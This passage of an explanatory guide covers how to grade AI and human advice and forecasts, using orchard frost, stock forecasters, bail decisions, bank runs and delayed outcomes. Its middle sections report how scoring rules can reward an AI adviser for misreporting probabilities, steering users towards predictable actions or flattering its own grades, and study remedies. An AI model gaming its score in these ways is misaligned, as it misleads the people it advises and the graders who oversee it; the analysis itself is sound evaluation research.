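Compared with not protecting, a recommendation to protect scores +$750 if frost comes and −$250 if it doesn't. A recommendation not to protect scores 0. Over the season, A scores 17 × 750 − 23 × 250 = $7,000, and B scores 8 × 750 − 2 × 250 = $5,500. This calculation requires the values of both protecting and not protecting for every night. Both can be known here because the grower's choice doesn't affect whether frost comes.

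A single score is weak evidence of whether the advice was sensible. When the chance of frost is 30%, protection loses money on seven nights out of ten but gains $50 a night on average. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, therefore recommends also checking whether an adviser's choices change with probabilities and stakes in the way a stated standard requires.

The grader can do part of that check without outcomes, by asking the adviser the same question with several prices for protection. An adviser that recommends protection at $350 but not at $250 is inconsistent. If it recommends protection at $250 but not at $350, it is acting as if the chance of frost is between 25% and 35%, assuming it is trying to minimise the grower's average cost. By asking about enough prices, the grader can recover a probability from an adviser that never states one.

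### Compared with what?

The score depends heavily on the alternative that the recommendation is compared with. Suppose, as before, that the 20 frosts came in four cold spells of five nights each. A grower who protected the trees whenever there had been frost the night before would have spent $5,000 on protection and lost $4,000 on the first night of each spell.

| Alternative | Its cost | A's score | B's score |
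| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always protect | $25,000 | +$12,000 | +$10,500 |
| Never protect | $20,000 | +$7,000 | +$5,500 |
| Protect after a night of frost | $9,000 | −$4,000 | −$5,500 |
| Perfect knowledge | $5,000 | −$8,000 | −$9,500 |

A beats B by $1,500 in every row, so A is better on the same nights whichever alternative is used. Whether either is worth having does depend on the alternative.

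The fairest test of whether the advice helped a particular person is to compare it with what that person would have done without it. The grader has to ask about the person's plans before they see the advice, since they may later misremember them. This comparison is less fair to the adviser, because one that serves beginners will look better than an equally good one that serves experts, whose own plans are harder to improve on.

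Usual practice, such as the rule that most growers in the district follow, gives every adviser the same standard and is easier to establish. The best action in hindsight shows how much room for improvement remains, but no adviser could have known it, so falling short of it isn't necessarily a fault.

### Whose values count?

The grower should supply the cost figures, because the grower pays those costs. Ehm and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Patton's argument that forecast users should specify exactly how they will score forecasts. Ehm and colleagues agree where forecasters are paid, but note that a national weather service has too many kinds of user for this to work. The service can instead publish a value curve, and users can find the point on it that matches their own costs.

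An AI adviser often talks to one user at a time, so it can ask what that user cares about. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives the example of a company seeking advice on moving a computer system. The company states in advance that completion time, reliability, security, reversibility and cost all matter. To get a numerical score, the company would also have to state how much each matters, because two companies with the same list could reasonably prefer different plans. A grader who sets these weights after seeing the results can make almost any plan score highest.

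Users may not know their own costs. The scores tutorial calls the lack of real cost-loss figures the method's most serious limitation. The figures are lacking partly because companies and governments keep them confidential. Some effects are also hard to price, such as the damage road salt does to cars and streams. But a range is often enough. A grower who is sure the cost-loss ratio is between 0.15 and 0.25 can choose A over C.

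### Cowles and the stock-market forecasters

Alfred Cowles, an American businessman, graded investment advice by its results in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). He covered 45 organisations from January 1928 to mid-1932, which included the crash of 1929. According to his main results, reprinted in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, 16 financial services made about 7,500 recommendations of individual stocks, which did 1.43% a year worse than the average stock. Stocks chosen by 20 fire insurance companies did 1.20% a year worse than average.

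Twenty-four publications, some from organisations that also picked stocks, predicted the direction of the whole market, so the average stock was not a useful comparison. Cowles instead compared them with investors who moved in and out of the market at random, and the publications did 4% a year worse. He also generated 24 random records. Passages quoted by The Irrelevant Investor show that the best of these matched the best real forecaster, and that the worst real forecasters tended to lose more than the worst random record.

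Cowles's verdict on one forecaster is still in dispute. William Peter Hamilton, editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, made 90 calls on the market in his editorials before he died in 1929, and 45 were right. According to *Fifty-Fifty* (Schuster, 2003), Cowles calculated that following them would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for staying in the market. *The Dow Theory* (Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar, 1998) re-examined the editorials and concluded that Hamilton had done well for the risk involved. An investor who sometimes leaves the market gives up some of its gains but also avoids some of its swings. Whether Hamilton's advice was good therefore depends on how much the investor minds risk, which Cowles's comparison of returns left out.

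In a follow-up, *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944), Cowles described how he scored vague commentary. Two readers separately judged how optimistic each forecast was, and he averaged their judgments. He treated a fully optimistic forecast as advice to keep all of an investor's money in stocks, a doubtful one as advice to keep half there, and a fully pessimistic one as advice to keep none there. If the market then rose 10%, these positions gained 10%, 5% and nothing. He compared each forecaster's compounded result with that of an investor who always kept half their money in stocks.

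Over periods of up to 15½ years, the 11 forecasters beat that investor by an average of only 0.2% a year. They had made 4,712 optimistic forecasts and 1,085 pessimistic ones, even though the market was falling for more than half of the period. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news, so a forecaster needs to be optimistic to stay in business. That would be an early case of approval rewarding bad advice. But he also suggested that forecasters may have expected stocks to keep rising, as they had for most of the previous 57 years.

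### Making free-text advice gradable

Suppose an AI adviser tells the grower, "It'll be clear and still this week, so I'd run the sprinklers in the lower orchard on the colder nights." Before the week begins, the grader can turn this into a record with five parts:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Run the sprinklers in the lower orchard from sunset to sunrise |
| Condition | Any night this week when the 6 p.m. public forecast gives a low of 2°C or less |
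| Measure | $250 for each night of sprinkling, plus $1,000 for each frost on an unprotected night, using a thermometer just beyond the sprinklers' reach |
| Date | Sunrise after each night, with the total on Monday morning |
| Comparison | No sprinkling, which is what the grower had planned |

If three nights meet the condition and frost comes on one of them, the advice scores 750 − 2 × 250 = $250.

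The condition needed the most interpretation, because "the colder nights" could mean several things. The best remedy is to ask the adviser what it meant while the grower can still use the answer. For old advice, the grader needs a fixed scale and more than one reader. Mathy and Roatta (2018), in *Forecasting the 1937-1938 Recession*, scored newspaper forecasts this way, giving "steady decline" −½ and "strong recovery" +½, and settled disagreements by discussion or averaging. Scores for *New York Times* forecasts had a correlation of −0.31 with industrial production two quarters later, so optimism tended to come before worse results. But the two readers knew how the recession had gone, which might have affected how they read ambiguous sentences.

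The date on which a recommendation is scored can determine whether it looks good or bad. Schuster describes a study of stocks recommended on the American television programme *Wall $treet Week* in 1983 and 1984. The stocks rose an extra 0.7% on the next trading day, but after a year they had gained 8.95% while the market had gained 13.05%. The right scoring date depends on how long the user plans to hold the stock, so it should be recorded from the start.

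The adviser shouldn't fill in the record alone. Under Della Penna's rule, advice may influence the decision, but the evidence used to grade the advice must come from elsewhere, such as hidden tests or later audits. A separate language model could draft the record, and the user could correct it before anyone knows the outcome.

Some advice will still be too vague to grade, such as "Keep an eye on the weather". As with a skipped forecast, the grader can fill in a default, here a score of 0, assuming that the grower did what they had already planned. An adviser whose recommendations usually do harm could still raise its score by being vague, but the grower would also be better off.

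## What if the advice changes the outcome it is graded on?

A grower cannot prevent a frost, but can prevent crop damage by protecting the trees. If a frost warning is graded by whether damage followed, it counts as a mistake when the grower heeds it and saves the crop.

Suppose the grower protects the trees on the 40 nights when Adviser A puts the chance of frost at 30% or 80%. Frost comes on 17 of those nights and damages nothing. A's total Brier penalty for the 40 nights is 7.9 if A is graded on frost and 9.1 if it is graded on damage. Grading on damage would also give a perfect score to a rival that said 0% on all 40 nights while the grower was following A. A reliability diagram based on damage would show an observed frequency of 0% for A's 80% forecasts.

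An outcome is action-neutral if it stays the same, and someone observes it, whether or not the user follows the advice. The overnight low is action-neutral if the thermometer is out of the sprinklers' reach. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) also uses weather as its example of an outcome that decisions don't affect. Share prices are close to action-neutral when the advice goes to one small investor, but not when it comes from a popular adviser such as *Wall $treet Week*, whose viewers probably pushed up the prices of the stocks it recommended.

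An outcome also can't be used to grade advice if nobody observes it. If an adviser persuades a buyer not to buy a house because the roof might leak, the advice doesn't change the roof, but the buyer never learns whether it leaked.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Statisticians call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

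Grading only the cases that ended in a signature bond would be misleading. Judges give these bonds to people who seem safe, partly for reasons that may not be in the file. Those people probably behave better than the others would have if released the same way, even when an algorithm gives both groups the same risk score.

The algorithm here is the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received this recommendation. An invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group shows what they can learn from that:

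| Result of hearing | Without the recommendation | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 540 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 110 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 350 |

Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 fewer of them, so 20 more must have faced cash bail needlessly. We can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of needless bail decisions. The recommendation also prevented 30 signature bonds that would have ended in a new arrest. Overall, the judge made 10 fewer mistakes per 1,000 hearings, which is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If needless bail is twice as bad, the recommendation did more harm than good.

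In interim data on 1,891 real cases, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge made the final decision in every case, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well the algorithm would have done alone. The uncertainty comes from cases where the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. In most disagreements, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, and the outcomes of those cases are on record. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have reoffended.

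The method scores each decision only by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. It doesn't estimate whether cash bail would have changed that outcome, which would require stronger assumptions.

### How accuracy can reward bad advice

Missing outcomes can also give an adviser a reason to misreport. Suppose disease threatens a row of trees, and the grower can afford only one treatment. Pruning has a 50% chance of saving the trees, and spraying has a 10% chance. The adviser knows this and gives a probability of success for each treatment. The grower picks the treatment with the higher probability, and the grader scores only the forecast for that treatment.

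| | Honest adviser | Dishonest adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast for pruning | 50% | 0% |
| Forecast for spraying | 10% | 10% |
| Grower's choice | Pruning | Spraying |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chance of saving the trees | 50% | 10% |

The dishonest adviser gets the better score, and nobody discovers the dishonesty because nobody tries pruning. Spraying works about as often as the adviser said it would, so even the adviser's reliability diagram looks good.

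The Brier score reliably rewards honesty only when the forecast can't affect which event the grader scores. An honest forecaster expects the largest penalty when the chance of success is 50%, so the adviser gets its best expected score when the grower chooses the more predictable treatment. In this example, the adviser improves that score by steering the grower away from pruning whenever pruning's success rate is between 10% and 90%.

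Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper scores favour more extreme probabilities in this way. An AI adviser needn't plan the deception. If a developer tests many versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one, that selection alone could favour a version that steers people towards predictable actions.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that choosing a different score can't fully solve this problem. If the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no score that treats success and failure alike can guarantee honest forecasts, even for the action taken. They also showed that without some randomness in the choice, no score can make complete honesty strictly the best strategy. The adviser can change its forecast for a rejected action without affecting its score, as long as the user still rejects that action.

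### Paying for results

One solution is to reward success as well as accuracy. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) derives such a score, which Othman and Sandholm had already found for choices with two possible outcomes. It equals a bonus of 1 for success, minus the Brier penalty. The honest adviser now expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the dishonest one expects 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

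Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 to let the expert choose the action and to reward the expert in proportion to the value of the result, much like the orchard's score for recommendations.

Both methods require someone to put a value on each result, which is easy enough for a row of trees but much harder for advice about a career or a marriage. Hudson also warns that the reward can fail if the outcome changes what the user values or how honestly they report it. For example, if the adviser is scored on how satisfied the user says they are a year later, it could raise its score by persuading them to expect less. Rewarding the adviser only for results also gives it no reason to provide accurate probabilities, which the user may want for other decisions.

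### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash describe all the proper scores for users who choose at random with known probabilities. A simple one divides the Brier penalty by the probability of the action that the user took. Suppose the grower uses the treatment with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The honest adviser's expected penalty is

0.95 × (0.25 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 ÷ 0.05) = 0.34.

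The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't lower its penalty by changing which treatment the grower is likely to use. Calling pruning hopeless would raise the expected penalty to 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59.

However, the grower has to spray one time in 20 despite believing that pruning is better, which lowers the trees' chance of survival from 50% to 48%. Each of those rare cases also counts 20 times in the score, so grading fairly requires many more of them. Spraying only 1% of the time would save more trees but make each rare case count 100 times. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, however rarely. For example, a doctor could hardly give one patient in 20 a drug that seemed much worse just to encourage honest advice.

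### Making advisers compete

Hudson's own solution is to have two or more advisers forecast the result of every action. Each adviser's grade is its score minus the average score of its rivals. For each action, the user believes whichever forecast is most favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

If two advisers forecast the treatments honestly, they tie. If one calls pruning hopeless while the other honestly gives it a 50% chance, the grower believes the honest forecast and prunes anyway. The dishonest adviser then expects a penalty of 0.50, while the honest one expects 0.25. If both call pruning hopeless, either can beat the other by telling the truth. Steering the grower towards spraying would make both forecasts more accurate, so neither adviser would gain on the other.

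The proof assumes all the advisers know the true probabilities. Real advisers know different things, and two copies of the same model might make the same mistake. Users may also be reluctant to trust the more optimistic forecast when advisers disagree. With two advisers, the user can usually average their forecasts instead, but with three or more this can fail unless the advisers can cooperate or the user chooses partly at random. Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment, where competition made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

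### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

Some advisers care which action the user takes for reasons other than their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains, so the mayor can grade the forecast either way. But the forecaster might still exaggerate the chance of rain, because the booking may be worth more to them than a good score.

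Boutilier's remedy is a payment that cancels out this interest. If the booking is worth $50 to the forecaster, the mayor can add $50 to the usual payment for accuracy whenever the ceremony is in the park. The forecaster then has no financial reason to prefer either venue and can gain only by being accurate. For this to work, the mayor must know how much the booking is worth. If the mayor has only a rough idea, the payment can limit the exaggeration but may not eliminate it.

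Della Penna considers advisers that can also influence their own grades. Paying an adviser more for accuracy can outweigh its interest in the decision, but not its influence over its grade, because larger payments also increase what it gains from a flattering grade.

### Predictions that help bring themselves about

A prediction can also affect an event directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI states a probability *p*, the actual probability in their example becomes

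*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast is honest here if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. There are three honest forecasts, but the best Brier score comes from a dishonest one:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

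An AI that tried only to minimise its penalty would say that a bank run was certain. Even if it had to be honest, the score would give it no reason to choose the forecast that keeps the bank safe over the one that probably ruins it.

Most effects are milder. Suppose the honest forecast for some event is 70%, and every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise the true probability by two. The adviser gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 77%, which raises the true probability to 71%. Exaggerating lowers its expected penalty only from 0.210 to 0.207, so the incentive to do so is weak.

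Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can bring that forecast as close to honesty as the grader likes, but the score has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee a forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

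Forecasts can also push events the other way. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. In Chan's model, the forecaster scores best by understating the favourite's chances. Chan also considers auditing forecasters and fining those who misreport. If the expected fine in the example above were the square of the misstatement, the best-scoring forecast would fall from 77% to 72.5%. Larger fines would bring it closer to 70%, but some exaggeration would remain under any strictly proper score. An auditor would also need some idea of the true probability, and it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

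Another approach is to stop rewarding the adviser for its effect on the world. The developer can repeatedly fit the next forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one, treating those outcomes as fixed. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, while one that starts at 65% rises to 90%. Both final forecasts match the probabilities that result from publishing them, but the bank's future depends on where the forecast started. Someone still has to decide whether publishing the forecast is a good idea.

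### Why a good forecaster can look biased

Economic forecasters face the opposite feedback when policymakers act to prevent the predicted outcome. Staff at the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation for the committee that sets interest rates. If the forecast is high, the committee may raise rates, which tends to bring inflation down.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu applied Mincer and Zarnowitz's straight-line test to these forecasts over successive ten-year windows. For the staff's year-ahead forecasts, the slope was close to the ideal of 1 around 1990, clearly negative by the mid-2000s, and later indistinguishable from zero. The forecasts were also too high on average in some long periods and too low in others. Economists usually take such results as evidence that forecasters are irrational or consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other.

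Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that a forecaster who simply minimises squared error can produce the same patterns when policymakers respond to the forecast and the forecaster doesn't know how strongly they will respond.

Suppose inflation will be 5% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank is equally likely to do nothing or to reduce inflation by the full gap between the forecast and the target. Its staff could forecast 4% or 3.8%:

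| Forecast | Inflation if the bank does nothing | Inflation if it acts | Average inflation | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.90 |

The 4% forecast is right on average, but the 3.8% forecast has a smaller squared error. With the lower forecast, the bank responds less strongly when it acts, so inflation varies less and is easier to predict. This outweighs the small bias. If the staff knew exactly how the bank would respond, they could allow for it fully and would have no reason to bias the forecast.

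This doesn't prove that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast well, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say other factors could contribute to the errors. But a poor result on the straight-line test is weaker evidence of bad forecasting when the audience acts on the forecast. The same would apply to an AI system whose forecasts of overspending lead managers to cut budgets.

"You will overspend by 20% if you change nothing" can be a good forecast even if the department makes cuts and stays within budget. Along with the probability or amount, the grader should therefore record whether the forecast assumes a particular action or accounts for the user's likely response.

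### Three ways to measure the effect of advice

When no action-neutral outcome is available, a grader can still try to estimate what difference the advice made. The main designs answer different questions:

| Design | What the grader compares | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomise access | Cases with and without the adviser | The effect of offering the advice to these users |
| Randomise the advice | Cases that receive different recommendations | The effect of recommending one action instead of another |
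| Reweight past decisions | Past cases in which people did what the adviser would recommend | The results if everyone followed the adviser |

A trial that gives people access to an adviser measures the adviser and its users together. Suppose following an adviser would save 30 more trees out of every 100, but only a fifth of growers change their treatment because of it. If those growers are typical, the trial would show a gain of six trees per 100. A worse adviser could do better in such a trial if its users recognised its good advice and ignored the rest. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points, which limited how much it could affect outcomes. The same caution applies to the Nairobi trial, where clinicians usually did not follow the red warnings in full.

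The combined effect is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to give these users the tool. It is a poor guide to how the same adviser would do with different users, or to how good its advice is when people follow it.

The developer can give every user a recommendation but choose it at random. Suppose half the growers are advised to prune and half to spray. If the first group prunes 40 percentage points more often and saves 12 percentage points more trees, pruning saves an extra 12 ÷ 0.40 = 30 percentage points among the growers whose choice depended on the recommendation. This calculation assumes that the recommendation affects the trees only through the choice of treatment, and that no grower does the opposite of whatever the adviser says. Some users will get advice that the adviser considers worse, so randomising is easiest to justify when the options seem about equally good.

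Reweighting uses decisions that people have already made. Suppose a new adviser would recommend pruning every diseased tree, and the grader has records of 200 trees:

| Disease | Trees | Pruned | Pruned and survived | Estimated survivors if all were pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 72 | 72 ÷ 0.8 = 90 |
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 6 | 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 78 | 120 |

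Of the pruned trees, 78% survived, but growers had mostly pruned the mild cases. Dividing each pruned tree's outcome by the share of trees pruned in its group corrects for this and gives an estimated survival rate of 60%. Rare choices therefore count for more, as they do in Chen and Kash's scores.

This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the tree's chance of survival. If growers judged the severity by eye and didn't write it down, the grader couldn't correct the 78%. Ben-Michael and colleagues use similar weights to adjust for which cases received the recommendation, but they don't assume that the records explain the judge's bail decisions.

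An AI developer can make future records more useful by having the adviser choose randomly between options it considers about equally good, and saving the probability of each recommendation. The developer can then reweight those records to estimate how well another version's recommendations would have worked for the same kinds of users. This works only for recommendations the original adviser had some chance of making. If it never recommended pruning a severely diseased tree, the records can't show what would have happened if it had.

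## What goes wrong when outcomes arrive late?

When a company asks an AI adviser which of its suppliers might fail within a year, the full outcome won't be known until the year is over. Grading the advice sooner can produce badly wrong scores.

Suppose the adviser gives each of 100 suppliers a 20% chance of failing within a year, and is exactly right, with the 20 failures spread evenly through the year. After three months, five suppliers have failed. The other 95 are still trading but could fail before the year ends, so only five outcomes are known, and all five are failures.

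A grader who scores only the resolved cases finds a failure rate of 100%, which makes the adviser look far too optimistic. A grader who counts the other 95 as survivors finds a rate of 5%, which makes it look far too gloomy. Both mistakes can also put the wrong adviser first. Here are the Brier scores of three advisers, each of which gives every supplier the same forecast:

| Forecast for every supplier | Resolved cases only, month 3 | Others counted as survivors, month 3 | All cases, month 12 |
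| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The accurate adviser ranks first only at the end of the year. Until then, one scoring method favours the alarmist and the other favours the optimist.

This error is delayed-feedback bias, which arises when a grader scores before all the outcomes are known and the early outcomes differ from the late ones. In this example, every outcome known before the last day is a failure, because no supplier can complete the year until then.

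### Grading by the due date

The safest fix is to score only groups of forecasts whose full term has passed, even though this leaves out some results that are already known. Suppose the adviser assesses 100 new suppliers at the start of every month for two years. By the end, 13 of the monthly groups have completed their one-year term, with 260 failures among 1,300 suppliers, or 20%. The 11 newer groups have had 110 failures so far. If the grader adds those 110 but leaves out the rest of the newer suppliers because their outcomes are still unknown, the failure rate rises to 370 out of 1,410, or 26%.

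A grader who can't wait a year can compare the results so far with what the forecast implied for that date. If the risk is spread evenly through the year, a 20% chance of failure in 12 months means a 5% chance in the first three months, which matches the observed failure rate.

This depends on knowing how the risk is distributed over time. If most failures come in December, when bank loans fall due, an accurate adviser might see only one failure by the end of March and seem to have greatly overestimated the risk. A better approach is to ask the adviser at the start for its own timetable, such as a 5% risk of failure by March, 10% by June and 20% by December. The grader can then score each forecast as soon as its date arrives.

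### Early answers on Metaculus

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured this problem using data from the forecasting site Metaculus. The data covered 435,259 yes-or-no forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024, including 35 events that were not due to resolve until later. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021.

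Those 35 events made up only 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the observed frequencies by 1.47 percentage points at a given forecast. This makes forecasters seem to underestimate how often events happen, and it can make those who overestimate look better calibrated than they are. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

To check whether timing alone could cause this, Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every date before the last. Once every event had reached its due date, the forecasts lay almost exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

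Some forecasts can't be fully checked for decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. That does not yet make the forecast wrong, because the places that have had no earthquake could still have one by 2038. Someone who wants to grade the forecast sooner could assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over 30 years then becomes about 4% over the first 11, and such figures can be compared with the number of earthquakes across the whole state. Lehmann would prefer that the forecasters had given a probability for each year, which would make this assumption unnecessary.

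Early resolution can also tempt forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who overstates the chance of an event gets a good score quickly if it happens soon, but may not be penalized for years if it doesn't. Someone who mostly cares about this year's ranking may find that worthwhile. Leaving early cases out of the grade won't fix this, because the forecasts have already changed.

### Customers who haven't bought yet

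Online advertisers face this problem thousands of times a day. They want to know the chance that someone who clicks on an ad will buy something (a "conversion"), but the purchase may happen as late as a month after the click. If the person hasn't bought anything after two days, the advertiser doesn't know whether to record a "no" or keep waiting.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed estimating the delay along with the chance of a purchase. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the model in detail. Write *p* for the probability that a customer ever buys, and assume that the delay before a purchase follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/*λ* days. If a customer hasn't bought by day *a*, either they never will, which has probability 1 − *p*, or they will buy later, which has probability *p*e^(−*λa*).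 The chance that this customer will still buy is therefore

*p*e^(−*λa*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*λa*)).

Suppose 20% of customers eventually buy, after an average of ten days. Someone who has just clicked has a 20% chance of buying. After ten days without a purchase the chance is 8%, and after 30 days it is 1%. In the model, the lack of a purchase is therefore weak evidence at first that the customer will never buy, and it becomes strong with time. The same reasoning applies to the suppliers. Of the 95 still trading after three months, 15 will fail before the year ends, so each has a 16% chance of failing in that time.

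Chapelle's model is slow to fit, so Safari and colleagues developed a faster correction. They first treat everyone who hasn't bought as a "no", which makes the estimated chance of a purchase too low. They then adjust for the share of purchases that should have arrived by now. In the simplest case, they divide the estimate by that share. If 5% of suppliers have failed and a quarter of the year's failures should have happened by now, the full-year rate is 5% ÷ 0.25 = 20%.

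If the grader is wrong about the delay, the grade will be wrong too. A grader who believed that half of all failures come in the first three months would calculate 5% ÷ 0.5 = 10%, and would conclude that the accurate adviser had predicted twice as many failures as it should have. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that real delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard curve. They also have long tails, meaning that some purchases come very late.

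If advertisers wait a full month to see which clicks lead to purchases, their models train only on month-old clicks and are badly out of date, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). In data from the advertising company Criteo, more than 58.7% of purchases came on the first day, so waiting for the rest means ignoring a lot of fresh information.

Advertisers can learn the usual delay within a few months because they see so many completed cases. Nobody has a comparable record of how long AI advice about pensions or careers takes to show results. For such advice, grading only groups whose outcomes have all arrived, or asking for forecasts with several dates, is safer than guessing how the delays are distributed.

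### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting for an outcome doesn't help if the grader loses touch with the people who took the advice. Lehmann notes that researchers who study how long things last often have this problem, for example when a participant misses a follow-up survey. Most of Penda's patients didn't answer a call made only eight days later, and even fewer would probably have answered after a year.

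Suppose that at the end of the year the company emails all 100 suppliers to ask how they are doing. Sixty of the 80 survivors reply, but only four of the 20 failed businesses do. Among those who replied, the failure rate is 4 out of 64, or 6%.

The grader doesn't know why 36 suppliers are silent, but can work out the lowest and highest possible failure rates. If none of the 36 failed, the true rate is 4%, and if all of them did, it is 40%. The adviser's forecast of 20% falls within this range, but so would many others. To narrow the range, the grader could pick nine of the silent suppliers at random and trace them through insolvency records. If four of the nine had failed, that would suggest 16 failures among the 36 and 20 overall. An estimate from only nine suppliers could be far off by chance, but random selection removes the bias that came from counting only those that chose to reply.

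A developer can also withdraw a model long before a one-year forecast is due, let alone before advice about retirement can be graded. The later Nairobi trial tested GPT-4o, which was two years old when the results came out. A withdrawn model's grade can still help someone decide how far to trust its developer or that kind of advice, but it is a weaker guide to the model that replaced it.

A late outcome is a better guide to the new model if the grader has saved the original questions and all the information the old model had. If the new model makes the same recommendation from the same information, the old outcome is evidence about both models. The cases where they disagree still need testing. The comparison only works if the new model hasn't learned how the old cases turned out, which is hard to guarantee.

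### When the answer changes

Some outcomes are reported on time but later revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. A month later, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), it raised the figure to 4.3%. If one adviser had predicted 3.5% and another 4.2%, their errors would be 0.1 and 0.8 points against the first estimate, but 0.8 and 0.1 against the second.

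That revision was larger than usual. According to BEA (2023), the first estimate moves up or down by an average of 0.5 percentage points after one month and 0.6 after two. The average gap between the first estimate and the latest one is 1.2 points, because BEA keeps improving its data and methods for years.

Waiting an extra month or two doesn't bring the estimate of GDP growth much closer to its final value. For 1983 to 2009, BEA found that its first, second and third estimates were all about 1.3 points away from the latest figures on average. Professional forecasts made early in the quarter were off by 1.6 points, so the first estimate was only slightly better. A grader who treats that estimate as the truth will blame forecasters for some errors in the estimate itself.

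The choice of data release can determine whether a forecaster seems to have any skill. Doelp (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasts from a long-running survey of economists with those of a simple statistical model, using the first, second, third and most recent releases in turn as the truth. Most verdicts were the same for all four. One exception was business investment three quarters ahead, where the difference in accuracy was clear with every release except the first.

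Question writers can avoid this problem by naming the release they will use before anyone makes a forecast. Good Judgment Open's 2025 question on whether the US would have two consecutive quarters of falling GDP uses the third estimate for every quarter except the last. For that quarter it accepts the first estimate, so that the question can close soon after the end of 2026. Using the first estimate is fairly safe when the question is whether the economy grew or shrank, since BEA says its current estimates get the direction right 95% of the time. It would be riskier for a question about the exact growth rate.

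The best release to name is the one the user's decision depends on. A trader whose bet pays out on the day of the first estimate needs a good forecast of that estimate, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. A company planning a factory cares what the economy actually did, so a later figure is a better test of the advice it gets.

### Testing on the past

A developer who can't wait can test an adviser on events that have already happened. In such a backtest, the adviser gets only the information available on some past date and must forecast what came next. The grader already has the answers, so the score is ready the same day. The method assumes that the adviser has no information from after the chosen date, and Paleka and colleagues show many ways this assumption can fail.

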